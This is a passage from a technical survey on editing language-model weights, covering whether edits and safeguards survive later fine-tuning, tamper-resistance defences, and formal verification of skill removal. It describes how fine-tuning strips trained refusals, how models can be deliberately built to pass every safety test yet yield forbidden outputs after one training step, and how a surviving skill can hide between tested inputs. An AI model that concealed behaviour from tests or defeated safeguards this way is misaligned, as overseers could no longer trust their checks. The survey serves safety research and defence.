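On two of the three models, AlphaEdit failed earlier than MEMIT, the method without a preservation constraint. BetaEdit lasted longest. On Llama 3, it needed both its leakage penalty and a projector recomputed every 1,000 edits to cover earlier edits. Without either one, efficacy fell to zero and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell to 10.0%. With both, the MMLU score was 57.4% after 10,000 edits, but the share of neighbouring facts that Llama 3 answered correctly fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2%.

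Lyu and colleagues included ordinary fine-tuning in their comparison on Llama 3 8B, again with 10,000 edits. Their test compares only the old and new answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94% | 84% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 50% | 49% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 67% | 58% | 52% |
| EvoEdit | 98% | 91% | 64% |

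Fine-tuning inserted the facts far more reliably than AlphaEdit but damaged neighbouring facts more. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, LoRA fine-tuning scored zero after 5,000 edits made one at a time. How developers apply the edits can therefore matter as much as whether they use a formula.

### Damage to other abilities

None of these edits concerned safety, yet they affected which requests the models refused. Suresh and Hariharan tested their edited models on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B started with the best score of the four models and kept it until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the weaker models.

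The model's general abilities also declined. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its efficacy score partly recovered over the same period, so a developer who tracked only the edited facts could have concluded that the model was improving.

The edited models often wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, where efficacy, generality and specificity all matched the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generates text. Replacing it seemed to fix the output of the unedited models but not of the edited ones, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from the software or from the edits.

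AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, a newer model, but less well on two others. After 2,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 45.3% of cases on Gemma 2 2B and 48.9% on Phi-3 3.8B. Gemma 2 normalises an MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so later layers don't receive the exact value that the edited matrix returns. This can stop an edit from having its intended effect, but it doesn't affect the preservation proof, because identical outputs remain identical after normalisation.

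Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's combined weight matrices cause the software to edit in the wrong place. However, Phi-3 scored 46.4% before any edits, while the other unedited models scored between 8% and 22%, so the test may not have measured Phi-3's knowledge properly.

### Merging separately edited models

Several hospitals might each want to correct a shared model without showing one another their edits. Each could compute an AlphaEdit update on its own copy and send it to a central server. If the server adds the updates, the sum stays within the same approximate null space. *FedAlphaEdit* tests this on GPT-2 XL with ten clients, each making 500 edits.

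| How the server combines the updates | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts preserved | Share of update outside the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging (all edits made together) | 97.1% | 64.4% | about 0 |
| Sum | 51.2% | 51.1% | about 0 |
| Average | 31.2% | 77.2% | about 0 |
| Weighting designed for MEMIT | 79.7% | 60.2% | 14% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% | about 0 |

Simply summing the clients' updates satisfies the constraint almost perfectly but preserves the fewest neighbouring facts. Each client calculates its update without accounting for the others, so the changes add up where their keys overlap. Averaging the updates avoids this but shrinks every edit to a tenth of its size.

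CollabEdit, an earlier merging method, instead multiplies each update on the right by CᵢC⁻¹, where Cᵢ is KᵢKᵢᵀ for that client's keys and C is the total over all clients. This works for MEMIT but can break a null-space constraint. The earlier example update, with rows (0, −0.75) and (0, 0.25), adds (−0.6, 0.2) for the key (0.6, 0.8) and does not change the value for the protected key (1, 0). If a second client edits the key (0, 1), the weighting turns the first client's update into one with rows (−1, 0) and (0.33, 0). The weighted update still makes the intended change for the first client's key and, as designed, no longer affects the second client's key. But it now moves the protected key's value by 1.05, and the second client's update would cancel this shift only by coincidence.

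With 5,000 edits in total, the success rate under this weighting fell as the number of clients grew, from 93.8% for two clients to 87.3% for five and 79.7% for ten.

*FedAlphaEdit* derives weights that suit AlphaEdit's formula. Each client's update Δᵢ is a matrix RᵢKᵢᵀP multiplied by the inverse of Nᵢ = PKᵢKᵢᵀP + βI, where β is the weight of the size penalty. Clients send both Δᵢ and PKᵢKᵢᵀP. The server multiplies each Δᵢ by Nᵢ, which undoes the inverse and recovers RᵢKᵢᵀP. It then adds up the results and applies one inverse for all the edits together:

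Δ = (Δ₁N₁ + Δ₂N₂ + …)(PK₁K₁ᵀP + PK₂K₂ᵀP + … + βI)⁻¹

This is the same update that AlphaEdit would compute from the pooled edits, provided that every client's keys come from the same state of the model. It therefore leaks exactly as much as AlphaEdit does on those edits.

### Edits in different layers

That condition fails when clients edit several layers, because a change to a lower layer alters the keys that reach the higher ones. Suppose a protected prompt originally produces the key k at a higher layer, and edits below shift it to k + e. The edited layer then returns

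(W + Δ)(k + e) = Wk + Δk + (W + Δ)e.

The preservation constraint controls only Δk. Even if that term is exactly zero, the layer passes on the shift e through both its original weights and its update. Leakage in one layer can therefore cause further changes in the next, which the per-layer bounds don't include. The same applies to earlier edits. EvoEdit protects the keys it recorded when it made each edit, but the same prompts may produce different keys after later changes to lower layers.

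*FedAlphaEdit* measures this effect by comparing its merged update with the one from pooled edits. When the clients edited five layers of GPT-2 XL, the two differed on average by 45% of the size of the pooled update, and the difference grew from the lowest edited layer to the highest. When they edited only the last of the five, the difference fell to 1.8%, and the gap in edit success shrank from 2.4 points to at most 0.1. The paper attributes the remaining difference to low-precision arithmetic, which gives slightly different keys depending on which prompts the software processes together.

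## Does an edit survive later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can change an edited matrix and, like edits to lower layers, can shift the keys that reach it. Developers often fine-tune a model for new tasks after editing it, so the edit has to survive training that its designer may not control.

### What a later update does to an edited fact

Suppose an edit makes a layer return v\* for the key k\*, so that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*. Later training then adds a further update F to the same matrix. If the key stays the same, the layer returns

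(W + Δ + F)k\* = v\* + Fk\*.

Fine-tuning moves the output by Fk\*, a term that doesn't contain Δ, so no property of the edit, such as its rank, size or null space, limits this shift. In the two-dimensional example, the edited key (0.6, 0.8) should return (0, 1). If training adds 1 to the upper-left entry of the matrix, the key returns (0.6, 1). That shift is about as large as the change the edit made, and it is the same whether the edit came from ROME, AlphaEdit or gradient descent.

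The edit persists at its layer if fine-tuning leaves the key k\* unchanged and the weight update F satisfies Fk\* = 0. For a LoRA update F = BA, Ak\* = 0 is enough to satisfy the second condition. Developers can impose this constraint during fine-tuning, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include it.

If training also changes lower layers, the key becomes k\* + e and the layer returns

v\* + Fk\* + (W + Δ + F)e.

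The edit now matters, through Δe. If e is (0, −0.1), the null-space edit from the example loses 12.5% of the intended change R, and the smallest update loses 8%. If e is (−0.1, 0), the null-space edit loses nothing and the smallest update loses 6%. Which edit is more fragile therefore depends on how training moves the keys.

Even a layer that still returns v\* may not give the right answer, because training can change how later layers respond to v\*.

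### How many edits are left after ordinary fine-tuning?

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND (which uses a trained auxiliary network to turn gradients into edits), then fine-tuned them, mostly on common-sense questions. The table shows the share of edited zsRE questions that the models answered correctly.

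| Model | Method | Edits | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 100 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 100 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 1,000 | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
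| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.8% | 50.0% | 74.6% |

Some of the paper's averages and superlatives conflict with its detailed results, so the individual table rows are more reliable. They show no simple ranking of fine-tuning methods by how much they damage edits. Full fine-tuning removed most edits from Llama 2 but hardly affected 1,000 edits to GPT-J, which LoRA damaged more.

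AlphaEdit's edits were often, but not always, more fragile than MEMIT's. After LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 2 with 100 edits, AlphaEdit lost 35 points and MEMIT lost 10. On GPT-J with 1,000 edits, both lost about 15 points.

Cheng and colleagues conjecture that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in the null space, in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. Changes in those directions wouldn't affect the fine-tuning loss, so training could overwrite the edits without raising the loss. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. Plain gradient descent doesn't change a linear layer along directions that the training keys don't use, so something else would have to overwrite the edits, such as LoRA's random starting values or Adam's rescaling of gradients. Fine-tuning could also weaken an edit by shifting the keys, without changing the edited matrix.

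Another experiment shows that freezing the edited layers isn't enough to preserve the edits. Before fine-tuning, all 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact had succeeded. Fine-tuning only the other layers lowered the success rate to 60.3%, and fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8%. Freezing the edited layers makes F zero there, but the keys and the later layers can still change.

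Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training either group of layers erases more edits than training all layers, which left 90.55% in this comparison. That conclusion is doubtful because the model in the comparison is labeled Llama 2, but 90.55% is exactly the paper's main result for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The main results for Llama 2 are 52.4% after LoRA and 56.9% after DoRA, slightly below the results for training either group of layers alone.

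### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can make a model forget any fact, so the losses above don't show whether edited facts are forgotten more easily than others. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that the model had learned in pretraining. They removed fine-tuning texts that shared important words with either set, so that the training wouldn't directly contradict or reinforce the facts.

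Each edit changed one fact, using ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, or MALMEN, which trains a network to propose weight changes and then uses a least-squares formula to combine them. Every edit succeeded at first. The table shows what Llama 3 8B retained after further training on instructions and replies.

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
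| Fine-tuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

The pretrained facts had already dropped from 100% to about 80% when the researchers made the edits, and later training had little further effect on them. Edited facts from ROME and from single-layer fine-tuning were much more fragile, so the fragility isn't specific to closed-form methods. MALMEN may have done better because of where it edits. It changed layers 27 to 32, whereas ROME changed layer 6 and fine-tuning changed layer 1.

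Whether an edit survives also depends on the type of training data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived better than the other methods' edits when the later training used short factual statements in the same format as the edits, but they did badly after training on ordinary web text. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts are more robust than edited ones because the model learned them from many different phrasings and stores them across many layers.

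An edit can fade during fine-tuning even when the edited model gives the new answer a high probability. In one example, GPT-2 XL gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, the top answers were Intel (24.7%), Nokia (14.7%) and Google (8%), so the original answer had not returned. Cheng and colleagues found similar cases. A safety edit could fail in the same way, leaving behaviour that matches neither the edited model nor the original. A developer who checks only whether the old behaviour has returned would miss this failure.

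Freezing more of the model can help preserve an edit. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, then trained only the layers after layer 40. The model retained edited facts roughly as well as pretrained ones. This is partly because the key can't shift when every lower layer is frozen, and F is zero at the edited layer, so that layer still returns exactly v\*. The residual stream also stays the same up to layer 40, so only the last few layers can undo the edit. However, freezing leaves fewer weights for learning the new task, and in these experiments the model needed more training to reach the same result.

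### Do trained safeguards last longer?

Refusals that a model learns through training are also easy to remove. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five had extra training intended to make their safeguards resist tampering. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly fine-tuning, and searched for the most damaging settings that lowered a general knowledge score by no more than 10%.

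They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the average score above 0.74. They then trained three models with each of seven published defences. Four of the defences left the average score after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's score, for both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Two others severely reduced the Llama models' general abilities, and most of the harmfulness still returned.

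Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. In the best result, a tuned defence on Qwen3 8B lowered the harmfulness score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same defence failed against the full attack.

Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores, though by less. The two studies show that neither edits nor trained safeguards can be relied on to survive fine-tuning. They can't show which lasts longer, because Hossain and colleagues did not test closed-form safety edits, and most of their tests involved deliberate tampering, whereas Cheng and colleagues used ordinary training data.

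### Why outputs cannot prove persistence

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test can certify a model as robustly aligned, even with unlimited queries. The paper calls a model aligned if it never gives any output from a stated set of forbidden input–output pairs, and robustly aligned for a training set if it stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that set. The theorem holds under mild technical conditions for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty training set, even a completely harmless one.

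The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose two consecutive matrices compute W₂W₁x, and let A be any invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ gives

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x.

The edited model gives the same output as the original for every input, so querying them cannot distinguish them. But their gradients differ, so the same training step can change their outputs differently. Bakman and colleagues prove that A can be chosen so that one step on the chosen training set makes the edited model produce a chosen forbidden output.

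Two versions of a model can give the same output but respond differently to the same fine-tuning step. Suppose the model's push towards refusal is w₁w₂x. One version has weights (1, 1) and another has (10, 0.1), so both give 1 when x is 1. A training step lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99 and the push falls to about 0.98. In the second, w₁ falls to 9.999 and w₂ falls to 0, so the push disappears.

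A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs hidden in this way, which appear after one step, can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. Passing every test beforehand places no upper limit on that number.

These theorems show that fragile versions of a model can exist, not that most models are fragile. Bakman and colleagues also deliberately built fragile versions of real language models, which passed standard tests of safety, privacy or honesty but failed after one fine-tuning step on harmless data. Because the fragility was deliberate, the experiments don't show how often it arises by accident.

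The argument also applies to mathematical proofs about behaviour. A proof that a model refuses every prompt in some set also holds for every other model that computes the same function, including the fragile ones, so it can't by itself establish that the refusals will survive fine-tuning. An auditor who has the weights can learn more. In the two-number example, calculating the gradients shows which version is fragile.

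### Proofs that limit the later update

We can prove that an edit survives later fine-tuning if we assume a limit on how much that training changes the weights. In the lock-picking example from the start, the edit adds a push of 4 towards refusal for the key (1, 0). If the key stays the same and the fine-tuning change F has a spectral norm of at most 1, the push can't fall below 3, whatever data and optimiser produced F.

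*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) extends this idea to whole networks. Its method calculates a region of weight space in which every setting of the weights keeps a stated property. It does this with abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. A developer can then accept any update that stays inside the region. The method applies to any starting weights, so an edited model has no special advantage over a trained one.

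For large language models, a simple limit on the size of the update guarantees little about behaviour. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) bounds the change in the rate of unsafe answers by L times the size of the weight change, where L measures how sensitive that rate is to the weights. The experiments don't estimate L, which could be very large. If the model always picks its most probable token, a tiny change in the weights can also abruptly change the answer. The paper therefore describes the bound as a statement about staying close to the starting model, "not a safety certificate".

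*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) has a similar conditional theorem for a fine-tuning method that adds a penalty, the anchor loss, to protect parts of the model involved in refusals. If the anchor loss is at most ε after training, the average probability of refusing harmful prompts has changed by at most C√ε. Reducing the anchor loss 100-fold therefore tightens the bound only 10-fold, and the bound is useful only if the constant C is small enough. As with the other results, the guarantee depends on constraining or checking the later training, which a developer who releases the weights can't enforce.

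### Can an edit make later training harder?

A closed-form edit can instead try to prevent later training from working. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents an edit of this kind, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation). It uses the same freedom to rewrite weights as the proof by Bakman and colleagues, but for defense.

Gradient descent has to take small steps where the loss curves sharply, or it overshoots and the error grows. Suppose a model's output is w₁w₂, the loss is half the squared error, and the current output is correct. The sharpest curvature is then w₁² + w₂². With weights (1, 1), the curvature is 2, and steps smaller than 1 are stable. With weights (1,000, 0.001), the output is the same, but the curvature is about a million and steps must be smaller than 0.000002. If the whole model uses a step size that small, most of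 the other weights hardly move.

SpecDef does this to selected weight matrices. It uses a singular value decomposition to write a matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values. It multiplies the largest of these by a factor α, often 10,000 or more. It inserts a new linear layer that divides the same components by α, so the two matrices together compute exactly what the original did. For GPT-OSS 20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, the calculation takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers.

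Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss's curvature that grows in proportion to the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The bound also depends on neighbouring parts of the network and can be weak if their main directions align badly. Higher curvature increases the standard worst-case estimate of how many steps training needs. For Nesterov's method, which has the best possible worst-case rate among methods that use only gradients, the estimate grows with the square root of the curvature, so a 10,000-fold increase in curvature raises it about 100-fold.

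A worst-case estimate doesn't guarantee that every training run will be slow. In the experiments, small values of α sometimes made training faster, because they also made the gradients larger. The method is meant for values of α so large that training either breaks down or makes no progress.

With large values of α, SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. One test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which an earlier method had removed hazardous biological knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on questions about this knowledge above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, training broke down within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and the score stayed at about 20%. In a separate test of harmful fine-tuning, some runs still succeeded with α at 10,000, but none did at a million. Before any fine-tuning, SpecDef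 changed scores on general tests by at most about one point, even with α at a billion.

SpecDef blocks all training, including harmless adaptation and safety improvements, so it doesn't make an edit compatible with later training. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods might block training only on certain kinds of data.

The paper also proves a limit on its own approach. An adversary who understands the method can restore normal training by making the model larger, with an overhead that grows linearly with model size. Raising α increases this overhead, but only slowly. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the defence took about 4 times as many parameters when α was 100,000 and about 10 times as many when it was 10 million. Under the paper's assumptions, the limit applies to any method that keeps the function the same and slows training by increasing curvature.

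Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef can help prevent someone from removing safeguards by accident, and it makes attacks harder for people with little skill or money, but it can't guarantee security against a well-funded attacker.

### Re-applying the edit after each fine-tune

A developer who controls the final model can edit it again. For a factual edit, the developer recomputes the key and the layer's current output, then applies the formula to the new weights. ROME's formula will again make the layer return exactly the target value. But later layers have changed, so the old target value may no longer produce the right answer, and the developer may have to repeat the gradient search that found it.

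Safety edits can be even cheaper to re-apply. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compute an update once from an original, safety-trained model and add it to any model that others have fine-tuned from that original. For each edited matrix, the update is

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW)

where v is a direction of length one that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In the main version, every block of the transformer has its own direction. The update has the same form as the edit by Sun and colleagues, so on the original model it multiplies the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single GPU for a model with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

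The guarantee is weaker on a fine-tuned model because the stored update was computed from the original W. Suppose that for some input, the original matrix's output has a component of 1 along v, and fine-tuning has reduced it to 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the patch adds 0.2 and brings the component to 0.7. The patch adds the same amount for that input regardless of what fine-tuning did, and it doesn't detect or reverse the change.

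Han and Takahashi tested the patch on publicly available fine-tuned models from four families. They gave each model four scores, for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows average scores for the original model, the fine-tuned models, and the fine-tuned models with the patch. Higher scores are better.

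| Model family | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Average of all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.8 → 50.9 → 59.3 | 27.4 → 30.0 → 27.9 | 40.2 → 36.1 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.0 → 64.7 → 68.2 | 46.4 → 26.3 → 24.4 | 51.0 → 43.3 → 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 → 66.0 → 67.2 | 35.1 → 31.3 → 26.9 | 52.8 → 46.7 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55.0 → 52.7 → 58.3 | 44.6 → 41.1 → 33.5 | 54.4 → 50.8 → 50.5 |

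The patch increased refusals of harmful requests in every model family, including the two where fine-tuning had not reduced them on average. It also made models, especially the largest, refuse more harmless requests. On the Llama 3.2 1B models, it recovered about 55% of the overall safety loss from fine-tuning. These models include the base model, which has had no instruction training and accounts for nearly half of the group's total safety gap.

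Three of the eight Llama 3.2 1B models had lower overall scores after the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points, which the average doesn't show. For one of them, replacing the harmless prompts used to calculate v with ordinary instructions changed a 1.8-point loss into a 0.5-point gain.

Han and Takahashi compared the patch with two other methods on the same eight models. The patch raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 8.5 points, and RESTA, which adds a safety vector to all the weights, raised it by 5.9. Each raised the overall average by 2.3 points. SafetyLock, which steers the model's internal state while it runs, raised the refusal score by 5.8 points but lowered the overall average by 2.4, mainly because the models refused many more harmless requests.

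These differences are uncertain. Three language models rated the replies, and all three ratings matched for only 22.4% of them. Using a single model's ratings sometimes changed a measured safety gain into a loss. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find v. Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt to the patch, and they do not claim that it is robust against such attackers.

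A company that hosts its own fine-tuned models can re-apply the edit before each release and test the result, but someone who downloads the weights can skip this step or remove the edit.

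## Can the behaviour of an edited model be proved?

A developer who re-applies an edit before each release can test the result, but the tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs. The developer states a claim about a network's output over a region of inputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove it. The verifier needs only the claim and the finished weights, so it works the same way whether a formula or training produced them.

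### How a verifier works

Exact verifiers use proof by contradiction. They express the assumption that some input in the region breaks the claim as equations and inequalities, and pass these to a solver. The claim is false if the solver finds such an input, and holds throughout the region if the solver shows that none exists.

Suppose an edited network has one input x, between 0 and 1, and the output

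g(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.1

where a positive output means that the network explains how to pick a lock. The claim is that g(x) is never positive. Each ReLU either passes on its input or returns zero, so the solver can treat these as separate cases. If x is at most 0.5, the first ReLU returns zero and g(x) = −x − 0.1, which is positive only for x below −0.1. If x is above 0.5, g(x) = x − 1.1, which is positive only for x above 1.1. Neither can happen inside the region, so the claim is true.

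Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so exact solvers soon become too slow. Bound propagation instead computes limits on each neuron's output and carries them forward layer by layer. In the example, both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, so g(x) lies between −1.1 and 0.9. These limits don't prove the claim, because they allow the first ReLU to be 1 while the second is 0, which no x produces. Better methods bound each ReLU with straight lines. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is at most x, and ReLU(x) equals x. So g(x) is at most x − x − 0.1 = −0.1, which proves the claim.

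Bound propagation proves only true claims, but it can fail to prove some of them. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, even the tightest linear bounds on single neurons usually give a certified radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the exact one. Researchers have also had to derive the bounds by hand for each new activation function. Kern, Antal and colleagues automate this step in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) and verify up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods.

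### Proving removal and preservation

Uddin and colleagues apply both kinds of verifier to edited networks. Each network has two skills, A and B, and one output per skill, which is positive when the skill is active. The removal claim is that, after the edit, output A is at most zero throughout a region where it used to be positive. The two preservation claims are that output B is still positive where skill B should be active, and that it is still at most zero where skill B should be inactive.

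If removal holds on each of two regions, it also holds on their union, so a developer can prove removal over a large region piece by piece. Combining two edits, however, produces a different network, which needs its own proof even if removal has been proved for each edit separately.

To find the certified radius, the researchers widen the region by the same amount on every side. If the claim holds for one amount, it holds for every smaller one, so they can repeatedly halve the range in which the radius must lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, this takes at most 12 solver queries to find the radius to within 0.001.

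An output that stays below zero can still vary with the input it should ignore. Uddin and colleagues therefore also compare two copies of the edited network whose inputs differ only in the forbidden feature, and bound the largest possible difference between their outputs. On one small network, the edit reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. On another, where the two skills were deliberately entangled, the edit provably removed skill A but reduced the difference only from 63 to 10. On a small transformer, the difference fell to exactly zero. A zero difference is a stronger guarantee than linear guardedness, because even a nonlinear reader of that output couldn't detect a change in the forbidden feature alone.

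### Why passing every test is not a proof

Uddin and colleagues prove that tests of outputs can't certify removal by constructing a network that passes them and still has the skill. The construction uses three neurons:

t(x) = β[ReLU(x − c + w) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w)]

This function is zero up to c − w, rises linearly to βw at c, falls linearly to zero at c + w and stays there.

Suppose a tester checks the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. With c = 0.55, w = 0.04 and β = 100, the tent fits between two test points and has a height of 4. Let output A be the sum of a main pathway, the tent and the constant −2, where the main pathway is strong enough to make the skill active before the edit. The edit deletes the main pathway, leaving t(x) − 2. This equals −2 at every test point, so the skill seems to have gone, but it is positive between 0.53 and 0.57, where the skill survives.

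Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and a tent can be narrow enough to fit in any of them, so adding more points doesn't solve the problem. Choosing each input based on earlier outputs doesn't help either. Suppose such a procedure approves an edit that did remove the skill. Adding a tall, narrow tent between the tested inputs gives a second network with the same outputs at all of them. If the procedure is deterministic, it must approve this network too.

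The theorem doesn't cover random testing, but random tests can also miss a surviving skill. If the skill survives in less than a millionth of the region, 1,000 uniformly random inputs will miss it at least 99.9% of the time. A verifier can find the skill because it examines the weights. The theorem also assumes continuous inputs. Prompts are discrete, but there are far too many to test one by one.

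In a demonstration, an edited network with two inputs passed 300 random tests and tests at 40,401 grid points. A solver proved that skill B was intact, but it also found an input for which skill A was still active. That input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

The researchers had designed that network to fool the tests, so they also searched for the same failure in ordinarily trained networks. They found it in none of the 160 networks with two or three inputs and in three of the 160 with four or five. All three had passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the preservation checks. None of two million further random inputs triggered the surviving skill, so with 95% confidence it occupies less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary users would almost never encounter such a small region, but an attacker might find it by searching.

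### Ablation, weight edits and steering

Ablation sets all of a neuron's input weights and its bias to zero, so the neuron always outputs zero. A narrower edit zeroes only the weight from that neuron to output A. Both are closed-form edits. A developer can also turn steering into a weight change by adding the steering vector to the biases. Uddin and colleagues can therefore check all three with the same verifier.

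The difference between steering and ablation can be proved for networks with one hidden layer. If steering subtracts a dose s from a neuron's input p, the neuron outputs ReLU(p − s), whereas ablation would make it output zero. The two edits have the same effect if s is at least as large as the neuron's highest possible input.

At smaller doses, more steering can bring a removed skill back. Suppose three neurons always receive the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and output A multiplies their outputs by 4, −4 and 2, adds the results and subtracts 1. Before the edit the output is 1, so the skill is active. A dose of 1 lowers the output to −1, which removes the skill. A dose of 2 also silences the neuron with the negative weight, which raises the output to 1 and restores the skill. A dose of 3 lowers the output to −1 again.

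Steering can also damage skill B. One common method steers along the difference between two average internal vectors. On a small network, this reduced the certified radius for skill B from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. Ablation and the weight edit left the radius at 0.0996. On a small transformer, no steering dose removed skill A while preserving skill B.

However, ablation isn't always harmless. The proof that it leaves skill B unchanged applies only when the network has one hidden layer and the ablated neurons don't feed output B. Ablation reduced skill B's radius from 0.0938 to 0.0742 in a deeper network, and from 0.0344 to 0.0125 in the small transformer.

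### How far the proofs reach

That small transformer has a residual stream of 8 numbers, two attention heads and inputs of six tokens. It uses threshold gates instead of softmax, the function that standard attention uses to weight tokens. The exact solver proved that the edit removed skill A for every possible token sequence, even with noise of up to 0.0156 added to the embeddings. The edit had to switch off both an attention head and three MLP neurons, because switching off only the attention part or only the MLP part did not remove skill A. Exact proofs soon become impractical for larger models. With a stream of 12 numbers and a single head, the solver exceeded its five-minute limit once the claim included noise.

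This solver can't exactly represent the exponentials and division in softmax and layer normalisation, so Uddin and colleagues used bound propagation for a standard transformer. Their largest model has two layers, four heads and a stream of 64 numbers. The edit blocked attention at particular positions, because a search had found no separable group of heads and neurons to remove. They proved the removal claim for all embedding noise up to 0.0091, and the two preservation claims up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. Gradient-based attacks first broke the three claims at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, so each claim's true radius lies between its proved value and the value at which an attack broke it.

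Swapping one token for another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the removal radius. The proof therefore covers slight numerical changes to a prompt's embedding but no paraphrase that changes a word.

Some proofs cover changes to the input text. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) present an algorithm that can prove, for a given trained transformer and fixed string, that adding any text up to a set length leaves the model's output unchanged. They tested it on a one-layer transformer. A useful assistant should not have this property for its system prompt, because its output would then not depend on what the user writes.

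Another obstacle, besides scale, is that lock-picking instructions have no exact definition, unlike the skills that Uddin and colleagues removed, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder.

### Repairing a network with a linear program

Provable repair searches for an edit that is guaranteed to meet a specification, whereas a verifier checks an existing edit. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) turns the search into a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers either find the exact optimum or prove that no solution exists. The solver works in many steps but doesn't follow the gradient of a training loss, so the method is neither a closed-form edit nor gradient fine-tuning.

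The main difficulty is that each weight in a ReLU network affects both the size of a neuron's output and which inputs activate the neuron. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The repair changes only the weights of the second copy, which computes the output. The active neurons for a given input therefore stay the same, so the output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the second copy.

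Their example is a network that, for positive x, computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

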